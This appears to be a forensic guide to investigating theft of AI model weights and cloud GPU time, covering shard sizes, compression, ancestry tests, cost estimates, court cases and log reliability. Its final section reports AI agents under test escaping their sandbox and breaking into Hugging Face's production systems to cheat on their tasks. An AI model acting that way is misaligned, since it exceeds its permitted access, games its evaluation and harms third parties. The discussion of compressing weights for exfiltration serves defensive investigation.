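Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small updates. The usual optimiser also keeps two running averages, called moments, for each parameter. For each parameter, a resumable checkpoint holds two bytes for the working weight, four for the master copy and four for each moment. Training commonly takes 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter because it also holds the gradients, which programs don't normally save.

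A 140 GB transfer from a 980 GB checkpoint may be a complete theft, because a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the other 840 GB. With all 980 GB, the thief could also resume the company's training run from where it stopped.

Real files rarely match these figures exactly. Model names round the parameter count; Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has about 70.6 billion parameters. Files of 4-bit weights also contain scaling factors and often keep some layers at 16 bits, so they tend to be a little larger than the formula predicts. Some tools count in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, but label them "GB", so a 140 GB model appears as 130 GB.

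### Shards, index files and hashes

Developers normally split a large model into several files, called shards. Suppose a company stores its 140 GB model as 28 shards of 5 GB each, with names such as "model-00001-of-00028.safetensors". Safetensors is a common file format for weights. Because each name includes the total, an investigator who finds just one in a log can tell how many files make up the set.

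An index file lists every tensor in the model and the shard that contains it. If someone copied shards 1 to 7, investigators can look up which layers those shards hold. Each safetensors file also starts with a header that gives the name, number format and shape of every tensor in the file. The first few kilobytes of a deleted file may therefore be enough to identify it.

Seven of 28 shards would typically hold about the first quarter of the layers, and the model can't run without the rest. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. The small files matter less than the shards because a thief can rebuild a missing index from the shard headers, and can often guess the configuration if the architecture is public. A private tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works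 with, is harder to replace.

Training checkpoints may be divided differently. Some programs have each GPU save its own slice of every layer, so if one file is missing, part of every layer is missing. Investigators need to know which scheme the company used before they can say what a partial set could be used for.

If the company recorded each shard's SHA-256 hash when it saved the model, investigators can recognise a shard even if the thief renamed it. They shouldn't rely on the ETag, an identifier that S3 gives each file, because the ETag of a file uploaded in parts is not a hash of the whole file and can change if someone uploads the same file with a different part size.

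### An ambiguous transfer of 36.5 GB

Suppose a flow log shows that an instance with access to this model sent 36.5 GB to an outside address. A full packet on the internet is typically 1,500 bytes, of which about 52 are headers, so the transfer carried about 35.2 GB of data. That matches the size of a complete 4-bit copy of the model, but also the size of seven of the 28 original shards, which would be useless on their own.

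It doesn't fit a zipped copy of the complete 16-bit model. In a common 16-bit format, eight bits record each number's scale (the exponent). Nikulin (2026) notes in *Unweight* that these carry only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other eight hardly compress. Lossless compression would therefore reduce 16 bits to about 10.6, and 140 GB to about 93.

Other records can help investigators decide between the two remaining explanations.

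| Record | Complete 4-bit copy | Seven 16-bit shards |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | All 28 shards, or an existing 4-bit version | Seven shards |
| Processes | A conversion program ran before the upload | Only a transfer program ran |
| Temporary files | New files totalling about 35 GB, perhaps deleted since | None needed |
| Bytes per uploaded file | Sizes that match none of the originals | Seven files of five gigabytes |

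The reads in the first row may not come from conversion, because a program that loads the model to answer questions also reads all 28 shards. They are better evidence of conversion if a conversion program made them and new files appeared soon afterwards. If the company already kept a 4-bit version to serve its customers, the thief did not need to convert the model, and investigators should look for reads of that version.

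Byte counts for individual files are the most useful of these records but can be hard to get. They may be in the transfer program's log or in the records of the storage service that received the files. If the thief downloaded the model from the company's bucket instead, the bucket's access log has them. A request can be for only part of a file, so a shard's name in the log doesn't establish that the thief downloaded the whole shard.

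Retries can inflate the total. If the connection fails after four gigabytes of a five-gigabyte shard and the program starts the shard again, the flow log counts nine gigabytes. Six shards with one such failure and a few smaller failures could produce nearly the same total as seven shards without any. The total can also be too low, because AWS flow logs sometimes skip records during a capture interval (and mark the gap), and Google's totals are estimates from a sample.

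Investigators should also look for similar transfers on other days, because four transfers of 36.5 GB could add up to the full 16-bit model. The data may also have been something other than this model, such as an 18-billion-parameter model, which takes up 36 GB at 16 bits, or a training dataset, which can be any size.

### A small transfer can still be a whole model

Even a transfer much smaller than 35 GB could contain a complete copy. Brown and colleagues measured how far they could compress a model if the recipient was willing to retrain it afterwards. They tested two versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column is calculated by applying the same compression to 70 billion parameters, which they did not test.

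| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Equivalent size for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 140 GB |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 18 GB |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 10 GB |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 5 GB |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 140 GB |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 26 GB |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 20 GB |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 13 GB |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but they retrained it on 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference is due to the shorter retraining rather than the model.

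They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to less than one gigabyte. They based that figure only on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test whether the resulting model worked, so an investigator shouldn't cite it as evidence that a one-gigabyte transfer contained a usable 70-billion-parameter model.

The number of bytes sent still sets a limit, because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). A 10 GB transfer therefore can't contain an exact 16-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, but it could contain a degraded copy of the whole model. Even the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in Brown and colleagues' main scenario, which takes up 3.6 terabytes, would shrink to about 113 GB at the 32-fold compression they assume.

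The file reads are therefore better evidence than the byte count, because a program has to read a whole model to compress it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the computing needed for compression could also be noticeable. If complete logs show that nobody read more than seven shards, and the thief could not access another copy, then the thief did not take a full model in any form.

A small file can also be valuable without any compression. If the company fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, everything it added may be in an adapter of a few hundred megabytes. Anyone who takes the adapter can download the public model and combine the two.

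### Accessed, transferred, recovered elsewhere

A statement that a model was "stolen" can hide large differences in the evidence, so it is better to grade each finding.

- **Accessed:** a record shows that someone read particular model files. Having permission to read them is not enough.
- **Transferred:** records show that those files, or data made from them, went somewhere outside the company's control.
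- **Recovered elsewhere:** someone found a model outside the company, and a comparison tied it to the company's weights.

Investigators should also state how much of the model each finding covers. In the 36.5 GB case, they might report that someone accessed all 28 shards and sent out enough data for a complete 4-bit copy. If they also found the conversion program and matching file sizes, they could report that the thief transferred a complete 4-bit copy.

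Of the cases described earlier, NovelAI's and Meta's models reached the third grade because strangers could download and run them. Fireworks' statement that its October breach "affected" unfinished models supports a finding of "accessed" at most. A finding in the third grade doesn't require one in the second. For example, people recognised Mistral's "miqu" from its answers, though there is no public record of how it left the customer that had it.

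### Comparing a suspect model with the original

The simplest check is to compare file hashes. If a suspect shard has the same SHA-256 hash as the company's, the two are identical for all practical purposes. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the weights differ, because any edit to the file, even to its header, changes the hash. Investigators can hash each tensor separately to find matches despite edits that don't affect the weights. For a suspected 4-bit copy, they can convert the original with the same tool and settings and compare the result with the suspect file.

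If the thief has trained the model further, investigators need a statistical test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The basic test relies on the order of the hidden units, the small processing elements within each layer.

1. Compare every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
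2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs are in the same order in both models. After fine-tuning, unit 1 usually still resembles unit 1, but in unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle.
4. Calculate the probability that a random shuffle would agree this well, and combine the results from all the layers.

The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing such a strong match between independent models. Zhu and colleagues found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was copied. The test also confirmed that miqu was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

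A thief can defeat the basic test by reordering the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which checks whether two connected parts of a layer give the same pairing of units between the two models. It worked between different architectures and could identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used when Meta pruned the model, or removed parts of it, to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models. They also tried the test on two models trained on the same data from different random starts. Three of the four p-values were unremarkable, but the fourth was 0.027, which would count as a match at the usual 5% threshold. Investigators should use a far stricter threshold, which would miss few real matches because their p-values are extremely small.

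*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares two models' embedding tables, which hold a row of *d* numbers for each token. The method calculates the rotation that best turns one table into the other, then finds the reordering of the *d* columns closest to that rotation. The score *s* measures how close it is, up to a maximum of *d*. The p-value is *d*! × e^(−s²/2), where *d*! is the number of possible reorderings. For a table with 4,096 columns, an unaltered copy would score 4,096. A score of about 245 is no evidence that the models are related, but a score of 250 gives a p-value below 10^−500.

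Zhang and Goldstein tested their method on LeaFBench, the benchmark in Shao, Li and colleagues' *SoK* (2025). At a 1% false-positive rate, it found every related model. Four earlier methods found between 37.4% and 99.2% of them, so the choice of method matters. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of deliberate changes to a model might evade their method.

Other researchers compare models using weight fingerprints, which are compact summaries of each model's weights. *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer GPU. It separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs without error, but 90 pairs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 3%. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint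 stayed stable after quantisation, which makes it relevant to a suspected 4-bit copy.

Pruning and merging are harder for some fingerprints to withstand. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that two older weight fingerprints failed after aggressive pruning, while its own similarity score never fell below 0.9879. Its fingerprint comes from attention patterns, so investigators have to run the suspect model to obtain it. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *SELF* (2025) linked a merged Japanese model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to its source models. Models that also handle images may need their own methods, since *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based methods designed for text models identified them poorly.

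### When the suspect model is only available online

The tests above need the suspect model's weights. If a competitor offers the model only as an online service, investigators can send it prompts but can't inspect its weights without the competitor's cooperation or a court order. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect, the original and unrelated control models, and count how often the suspect chooses the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that one came from the other.

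On more than 600 public models, 90–95% of the links that Nikolić and colleagues reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. Testing one suspected parent instead of searching among many is closer to a theft investigation, and precision was then close to 100%. More prompts revealed more real links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to detect similarities between models that had been trained in similar ways. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied of their two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the reported links were correct. A company with a medical model should therefore use other medical models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models altered to evade detection.

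*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that tests based on a model's answers are less reliable than tests based on its weights, because answers vary more. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by returning a set of possible sources that includes all the true ones with at least a preset probability. A set of several models would be a reason not to rush to accuse one company's former employee.

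Developers can make these tests easier by planting a secret response, an unusual answer to a particular question, before the model leaves their control. They can later ask a suspect model the same question. The main weakness is that later changes to the model can erase the response. *PREE* (2025) kept more than half of its planted responses after fine-tuning, while two earlier schemes lost nearly all of theirs. *FPEdit* (2025) had no false positives, but fewer of its responses survived as the researchers merged in more of a clean model. *EverTracer* (2025) detected fewer than 30% of its planted signals after three of four kinds of pruning, although the overall statistical signal was still better than chance.

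The table compares the tests with the clearest error figures. Upcycling means building a larger model from a smaller one's weights.

| Test | Access to the suspect | False positives | Result after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic test | Weights | Equal to the chosen threshold, if its assumptions hold | Survived 750 billion tokens of further training, but not reordering |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Weights, and running the model | Close to the chosen threshold on 141 unrelated pairs | Survived pruning, reordering and retraining of single layers |
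| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | All related models found at a 1% rate | Deliberate disguise may defeat it |
| *AWM* | Weights | All related pairs found at a 1% rate, with 90 unrelated pairs | Survived 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, pruning and upcycling |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Questions only | 5–10% of reported links wrong | Found 80–90% of derived models |
| *FPEdit* | Questions only, with responses planted beforehand | 0% | Weakened by merging |

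### Shared ancestors and marked copies

A positive ancestry test can have an innocent explanation. If a company built its model from a public version of Llama, a competitor's model built from the same version would match it even if the competitor had never seen the company's weights. Investigators should therefore also test the suspect model against the public one. They could also subtract the public weights from both models and compare what remains, since that is where the company's own work should appear.

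Distillation is easier to distinguish from copying. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out distillation, but distillation of this kind would not explain a strong match in the weights.

An ancestry test also can't distinguish a copy stolen from the company's server from one leaked by a customer, because both have the same weights. A watermark, a pattern deliberately added to the weights, can make each copy different. Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit code to one layer of a model. The code is intended to record when and where the company placed that copy. They could still read the whole code after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, but the ancestry tests involved billions or trillions. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark.

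Adding the mark took about a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU, so a company could practically mark every server's copy and every customer's. It would also need to keep a secure record of which code each copy carried. If the model later turned up elsewhere and its code was readable, investigators could use the code to identify which server's logs to examine first.

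## How is the stolen computing measured?

Victims tend to report stolen computing in dollars. Investigators can't tell much from a dollar figure about what the thief did with the machines, so they work out four quantities separately.

| Quantity | Formula | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours reserved | Instances × GPUs per instance × hours running | Launch and termination records, bill |
| GPU-hours busy | GPUs in use × hours the job ran | Tracker logs, checkpoint times, telemetry |
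| FLOP performed | Busy GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation | Chip specification, telemetry, model configuration |
| Money lost | Instance-hours × price, plus other costs, minus what the victim would have spent anyway | Bill, contracts, invoices, staff time |

The training run timed earlier from its checkpoints lasted about two hours and 47 minutes, on an instance that existed for three hours and four minutes. If the instance had eight GPUs, the thief used about 22.3 GPU-hours, but the owner paid for all 24.5 that the thief reserved.

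In the FLOP formula, utilisation means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job achieved. NVIDIA's utilisation reading measures something different, so an investigator who enters a reading of 100% will often overstate the number of operations by a factor of two or more.

### Three days on eight A100s

Suppose an intruder trains a model for 72 hours on a p4d.24xlarge, the eight-GPU machine from the November 28 intrusion. Each of its A100 GPUs can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

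```
GPU-hours = 8 x 72 = 576
FLOP      = 576 x 3,600 x (312 x 10^12) x 0.40 = 2.6 x 10^20
```

To estimate what this could train, investigators can use a common approximation for language models:

```
training FLOP = 6 x parameters x tokens
```

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses about four. The estimate is proportional to utilisation, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

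| Utilisation | FLOP in 72 hours | Tokens, 1-billion-parameter model | Tokens, 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 × 10^20 | 11 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10^20 | 22 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10^20 | 43 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 60% | 3.9 × 10^20 | 65 billion | 5.4 billion |

A rule of thumb for training from scratch is about 20 tokens per parameter. Three days would be enough to train the smaller model, even at 20% utilisation. The 12-billion-parameter model would need 240 billion tokens, which would take this machine about 200 days at 40% utilisation. If investigators find a working model of that size on an instance that ran for three days, the intruder probably fine-tuned an existing model or resumed a training run started elsewhere.

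The token count includes repeated passes through the same data. The script from the November 28 intrusion specified 100 passes, so 3.6 billion tokens would mean a dataset of only 36 million tokens.

### When the formula fails

The factor of six applies to ordinary training of a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The listing published by Brucato and Clark shows that the script also turned on gradient checkpointing. This technique, which is unrelated to saved checkpoints, saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which raises the factor to about eight. If the 40% utilisation includes this repeated work, the 12-billion-parameter model would process 2.7 billion tokens in 72 hours instead of 3.6 billion.

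LoRA lowers the factor to about four, because the program doesn't calculate changes to the original weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count. The formula also leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which becomes substantial in very long texts. It doesn't apply to cryptocurrency mining, since miners mostly use whole-number arithmetic.

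The peak rate depends on the number format. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, a sixteenth of its 16-bit rate, so investigators should check the job's configuration for the format.

If the configuration or a tracker's log survives, investigators can calculate the FLOP from the model and check the result against the hardware's peak speed. Suppose the timed run trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250,000 tokens per step. At 1.5 seconds a step, that is 10^15 operations a second, or 40% of the peak for eight A100s, which is believable. A million tokens per step in the same time would imply an impossible 160%, so either the configuration belonged to a different run or other machines shared the work.

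### The five-minute instance, repriced

At $32.77 an hour, the price Brucato and Clark used, the 72-hour job would cost about $2,359. That hourly price was out of date by November 2025. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) describes a 33% cut in the on-demand price of P4d machines from 1 June 2025. Vantage's *p4d.24xlarge*, a price-tracking page, lists $21.957642 an hour, which matches the old price less 33%. At that rate, the job would cost about $1,581.

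The intruder's script contains an estimated cost of $32.77 an hour, which may be where the old figure came from. Investigators should take prices from the victim's bill or, if that isn't available, from the provider's price list for the date, Region and operating system. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) notes that the price cut was slightly smaller for operating systems other than Amazon Linux. Brucato and Clark don't give the Region, so the corrected price is still an estimate.

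| | At $32.77 an hour | At $21.96 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, as it happened | $2.73 | $1.83 |
| 30 days, if left running | About $23,600 | About $15,800 |

Brucato and Clark label the monthly figure they report as a projection. It is an estimate of what the machine could have cost the owner if it had gone unnoticed, but the actual GPU charge was about two dollars. A projection can matter in a criminal case because US sentencing guidelines have long counted intended loss if it exceeds actual loss. The intruder terminated this instance after five minutes, so it would be hard to argue that they intended to run it for a month.

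### Taking legitimate use out of the bill

Investigators can estimate the loss better by adding up individual charges than by subtracting an ordinary month's bill from the current one. Subtraction is quicker, but the result includes any growth in the company's own work. AWS's detailed billing export lists usage by the hour, and investigators can match any instance IDs in it to the launch records. They can then look for charges that belong to neither the company's projects nor the known intrusion.

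If the thief's job shared a machine with legitimate work, the bill shows a single charge for both. The job scheduler's records can help divide that charge. A job that held three of eight GPUs for ten hours used 30 of the 80 GPU-hours, so three-eighths of the charge is a fair share. Without such records, investigators should report a range.

Discounts can make the charge for a particular instance misleading. A savings plan gives a customer lower prices in return for a commitment to spend a fixed amount every hour. Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists one such plan at $16.71 an hour for this machine. Suppose a company's plan covers one machine and an intruder launches a second. AWS charges $16.71 an hour for one and the undiscounted $21.96 for the other, and may apply the discount to the intruder's. The company's extra cost is $21.96 an hour whichever machine gets the discount. If the company's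 own machine was off at the time, the extra cost is zero, because the company had already committed to the spending.

The GPU charge is only part of the cost. The other items belong on separate lines, because a court or insurer may accept some and reject others.

- **Storage.** Disks and snapshots keep costing money after an instance terminates. At eight cents per gigabyte a month, a common AWS price, a forgotten two-terabyte disk like the one in the November 28 intrusion would cost about $160 a month.
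- **Network.** At AWS's standard nine cents a gigabyte, sending a 140 GB model to the internet costs the owner about $13. The charge says nothing about what the model was worth.
- **Licences.** Some operating systems and software carry hourly fees. The November 28 intruder also accepted agreements on AWS Marketplace, its software store, to use certain Claude models. Charges for such products can appear separately from AWS's own.
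- **Response.** This covers staff time, outside investigators, restoring systems and storing evidence. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts reasonable response costs as loss, and many civil claims under it require at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Security improvements that the company needed anyway are harder to claim.

Responding to a short intrusion usually costs far more than the stolen GPU time. Providers sometimes waive fraudulent charges, in which case the provider bears that part of the loss and the customer should leave it out of any claim.

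### One machine, several prices

The price of the same eight A100s depends on how the customer rents them. Holori's *ml.p4d.24xlarge* gives the price through SageMaker. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* covers machines that customers book in advance for a fixed period, and DoiT's *AWS EC2 p4d.24xlarge* tracks spot prices. The table combines these prices with Vantage's figures. All are recent, and most are for AWS's Northern Virginia Region.

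| Way of renting | Price per hour | Cost of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker, on demand | $25.25 | $1,818 |
| Ordinary instance, on demand | $21.96 | $1,581 |
| One-year reservation | $13.92 | $1,002 |
| Capacity Block | $11.80 | $850 |
| Three-year reservation | $9.37 | $675 |
| Spot, depending on the data-centre zone | $7.28–13.90 | $524–1,001 |

A customer's out-of-pocket loss should be calculated from the price on its bill. Thieves usually launch machines on demand, so the billed price is often the list price, but a company with a negotiated discount should claim the discounted amount.

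The provider's own cost is much lower in the short run, because it has already bought the hardware. NVIDIA's eight-A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so running it for 72 hours would use no more than 468 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $47 before cooling. If the machine would otherwise have been idle, electricity may be most of what the provider lost.

If another customer was waiting for the machine, the provider also lost a sale. This is plausible, since AWS described GPUs as scarce when it announced the 2025 price cut, but it needs evidence for the particular machine and time. In the November 28 intrusion, AWS had no p5.48xlarge available but did have a p4d.24xlarge, so the intruder's few minutes on that machine may not have displaced another customer.

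A company whose own GPUs were tied up can lose more than the rental price. If the theft delayed a training run by three days, the company could claim either the cost of renting replacements or the income lost through the delay. Claiming both would count some of the harm twice.

The attacker's gain from training a model is the lowest price they would otherwise have paid, which for this job might be the $524 spot price. If the run crashed and left nothing useful, the attacker gained nothing, although the owner still has to pay.

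### The Parks prosecution

The clearest public example of a court dealing with these measures is the case of Charles O. Parks III, who mined cryptocurrency on two large cloud providers from January to August 2021. He opened accounts under various names and told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he persuaded the providers to give him higher service levels and let him pay later. SecurityWeek reports that the indictment listed GPUs among the services he obtained.

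Billing and account records were central to the allegations. Reddick writes in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks had five accounts at one provider. Twice he started using a new account within a day of having one suspended for non-payment and fraud. An investigator who looked at one account at a time would have missed most of the loss.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* lists four amounts or outcomes from his August 2025 sentencing.

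| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Computing taken from the providers | More than $3.5 million |
| Cryptocurrency mined | Nearly $1 million |
| Forfeiture | $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz |
| Restitution to the providers | Left for a later date |

The Department of Justice describes the $3.5 million as the value of the computing resources, which suggests that prosecutors used the unpaid price of the services rather than the cost of supplying them. The department doesn't say whether that price included any discounts.

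The choice of price could affect a defendant's sentence, because the federal guidelines at the time recommended more prison time once a loss passed $3.5 million. It can also affect restitution, which is meant to cover the victim's actual loss. In *United States v. Ferdman* (2015), a federal appeals court overturned a restitution order based on the retail price of fraudulently obtained phones, because prosecutors had not shown that the phone company lost sales. A defendant who took GPU time from a provider could make a similar argument.

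Parks's mining brought in about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. Joshua Armbrust, who mined on his former employer's AWS account, brought in about 16 cents per dollar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025) puts the company's costs at over $45,000 and his proceeds at over $7,000. In both cases, measuring the theft by what the thief earned would have greatly understated the victim's loss.

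### What are stolen weights worth?

The cost of training a stolen model is often available, but it is an imperfect measure of the model's value and depends on the GPU price used. The 200-day run described above would cost about $106,000 on demand and $35,000 at the lowest spot price in the table. Neither figure includes failed experiments, data or researchers' salaries.

Training cost is also a poor guide to the weights' commercial value. An expensive model loses most of that value once a better one is free to download, while an adapter trained in an afternoon on rare medical records could be worth a great deal. Because the owner keeps the original, the theft may cause little financial loss if the thief hides the copy and never uses it. Publishing the copy, however, destroys the secrecy that made the model valuable.

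Trade-secret law offers other measures. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can award the owner's actual loss, such as lost profits, plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss. It can instead order a reasonable royalty, roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence to use the secret in the same way. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount. EU law similarly allows courts to consider lost profits and the infringer's unfair profits, or to base damages on a royalty.

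For weights, the royalty may be the most practical measure when the developer already licenses its models to customers who run them on their own machines, because those contracts provide real prices. But they usually limit how the customer may use the model, so investigators need to find out what the thief did with it. A degraded 4-bit copy would presumably be worth less than the original, and seven of 28 shards might be worth almost nothing.

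A company whose weights are stolen may be able to claim the training cost as development cost that the thief avoided, but US appeals courts disagree about when avoided costs count. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), one court upheld a $140 million award based on the research and development costs that Tata had saved by using Epic's information. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another threw out an award of about $285 million in avoided costs because TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and a court order already barred Syntel from using them. Under the reasoning in *Syntel*, a company has a weaker claim to the training cost if it recovers its weights before anyone exploits them, and a stronger one if the thief posts them online.

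Criminal courts can also struggle to put a price on AI secrets. In August 2026, the judge in Linwei Ding's case threw out his economic espionage convictions but left those for stealing Google's trade secrets. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. This suggests that the court attributed little or no monetary loss to the theft, since large losses raise the range steeply. The judge considered that range too lenient, sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution.

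## How far can the findings be trusted, and will they stand up in court?

An investigator can add up the GPU-hours and gigabytes correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Logging may have been off, an intruder may have deleted some of the logs, or an engineer may have had permission for a job that looked like theft. In a lawsuit or prosecution, the other side's expert will look for these problems.

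### When an empty log means something

Companies often announce after a breach that they found no evidence of exfiltration. This is good evidence that nothing was stolen only if a theft would have left a record. If investigators think there is an even chance that someone downloaded a model, and then find no download in the log of file reads, that chance falls only to the extent that the log was likely to have recorded a download.

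| State of the log | Chance that it would record a download | Chance of theft after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 50% |
| On for half of the buckets that held the model | 50% | 33% |
| On for all of them, with no gaps | 99% | 1% |

If the log was off, as it is by default at all three large providers, investigators can learn nothing from searching it. A report is more useful if it states which log the investigators searched, which files it covered and for what period, so that readers can judge what the search could have missed.

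Investigators need to establish which log settings were in force during the intrusion. On AWS, an intruder could turn off data event logging at 02:00 and turn it back on at 04:00, and the settings would look normal the next morning. Each change would leave a PutEventSelectors event in the default event history, which the intruder can't edit. Investigators should also search for StopLogging, DeleteTrail and DeleteFlowLogs events.

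### Deleted, late and double-counted records

If the customer has switched on signed digests, CloudTrail writes an hourly digest that lists the log files it has delivered, with a hash of each. It signs each digest with a private key that the customer never holds, and includes the previous digest's signature.

If an intruder edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in CloudTrail's digest. If the intruder deletes the file, the digest still lists it, and deleting the digest as well breaks the chain of digests. CloudTrail also writes a digest for hours with no activity, so investigators can tell them apart from hours whose records were deleted.

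The digests can't recover events that the logging settings excluded, or reveal that details supplied by the caller, such as the user agent, are false. Records on the instance itself, including shell history, normally lack this protection, so an intruder with administrator rights can rewrite them.

The best way to check a doubtful record is against a second one that the same fault or intruder could not have affected. A copy of CloudTrail in a company's security software will always match CloudTrail, so the match is not evidence that either is correct. The bill, the identity provider's login records and the logs of the service that received an upload are better checks.

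Clock errors cause subtler mistakes. Suppose a training program's log says that it finished uploading a checkpoint at 03:20:10, but the storage service recorded the file's arrival at 03:14:08. The instance's clock was about six minutes fast, and investigators need to correct every timestamp from that machine. They should check the difference again with a later upload, since it may have changed. CloudTrail records times only to the second, so it may not show which of two events in the same second came first.

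Records can also arrive after investigators have exported the log. An export made at 04:00 may lack some events from 03:55, or several hours of S3 access logs. Exporting the log again the next day and comparing the two copies will reveal most of the missing records.

Flow logs add up traffic over an interval, which on AWS is ten minutes by default. If an engineer logged in halfway through the interval, the total doesn't show how much data left before her login. Investigators can also count the same traffic several times. When an instance uploads 145 GB through a NAT gateway, the flow logs can record the data leaving the instance, entering the gateway and leaving the gateway, so adding all three records would give 435 GB.

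### An intruder or an untagged research job?

Companies often tag cloud resources with the name of a project or owner. An untagged eight-GPU machine running late on a Saturday in a Region the company never uses looks like unauthorised use, but it might belong to a researcher with a Monday deadline who couldn't get a machine in the usual Region. The table shows how investigators might test the two explanations.

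| Evidence to look for | If it was theft | If it was a research job |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier launches | Attempts in many Regions, often with new credentials | Capacity errors in the usual Region just before |
| Training code | No match in the company's repositories | A recent version from the researcher's project |
| Destination of the output | An account that nobody recognises | The company's bucket, or a known collaborator's |
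| Log settings | Perhaps changed shortly before the launch | Unchanged |
| The researcher's account of it | Denies launching the machine, or can't explain the job | Can describe the job and produce its results |

Investigators should give most weight to evidence that one of the explanations can't easily account for. A missing tag fits both explanations, so it should count for little. A researcher with a deadline has no obvious reason to turn off data-event logging, although an administrator might do it to save money.

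Shared credentials limit what this comparison can establish. If five researchers use one login and all deny launching the machine, the evidence may still show that the job was unauthorised, but it can trace the job only to the login unless device records can help narrow down who used it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of large-scale reconstruction because several parties investigated it using different records, although it was not a theft of GPU time or model weights. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for ways to cheat on the tests.

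Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

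Much of this reconstruction came from the attackers' own logs. The agents had taken over a code-testing application on another company's cloud and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there and matched the commands in them to records from its own platform.

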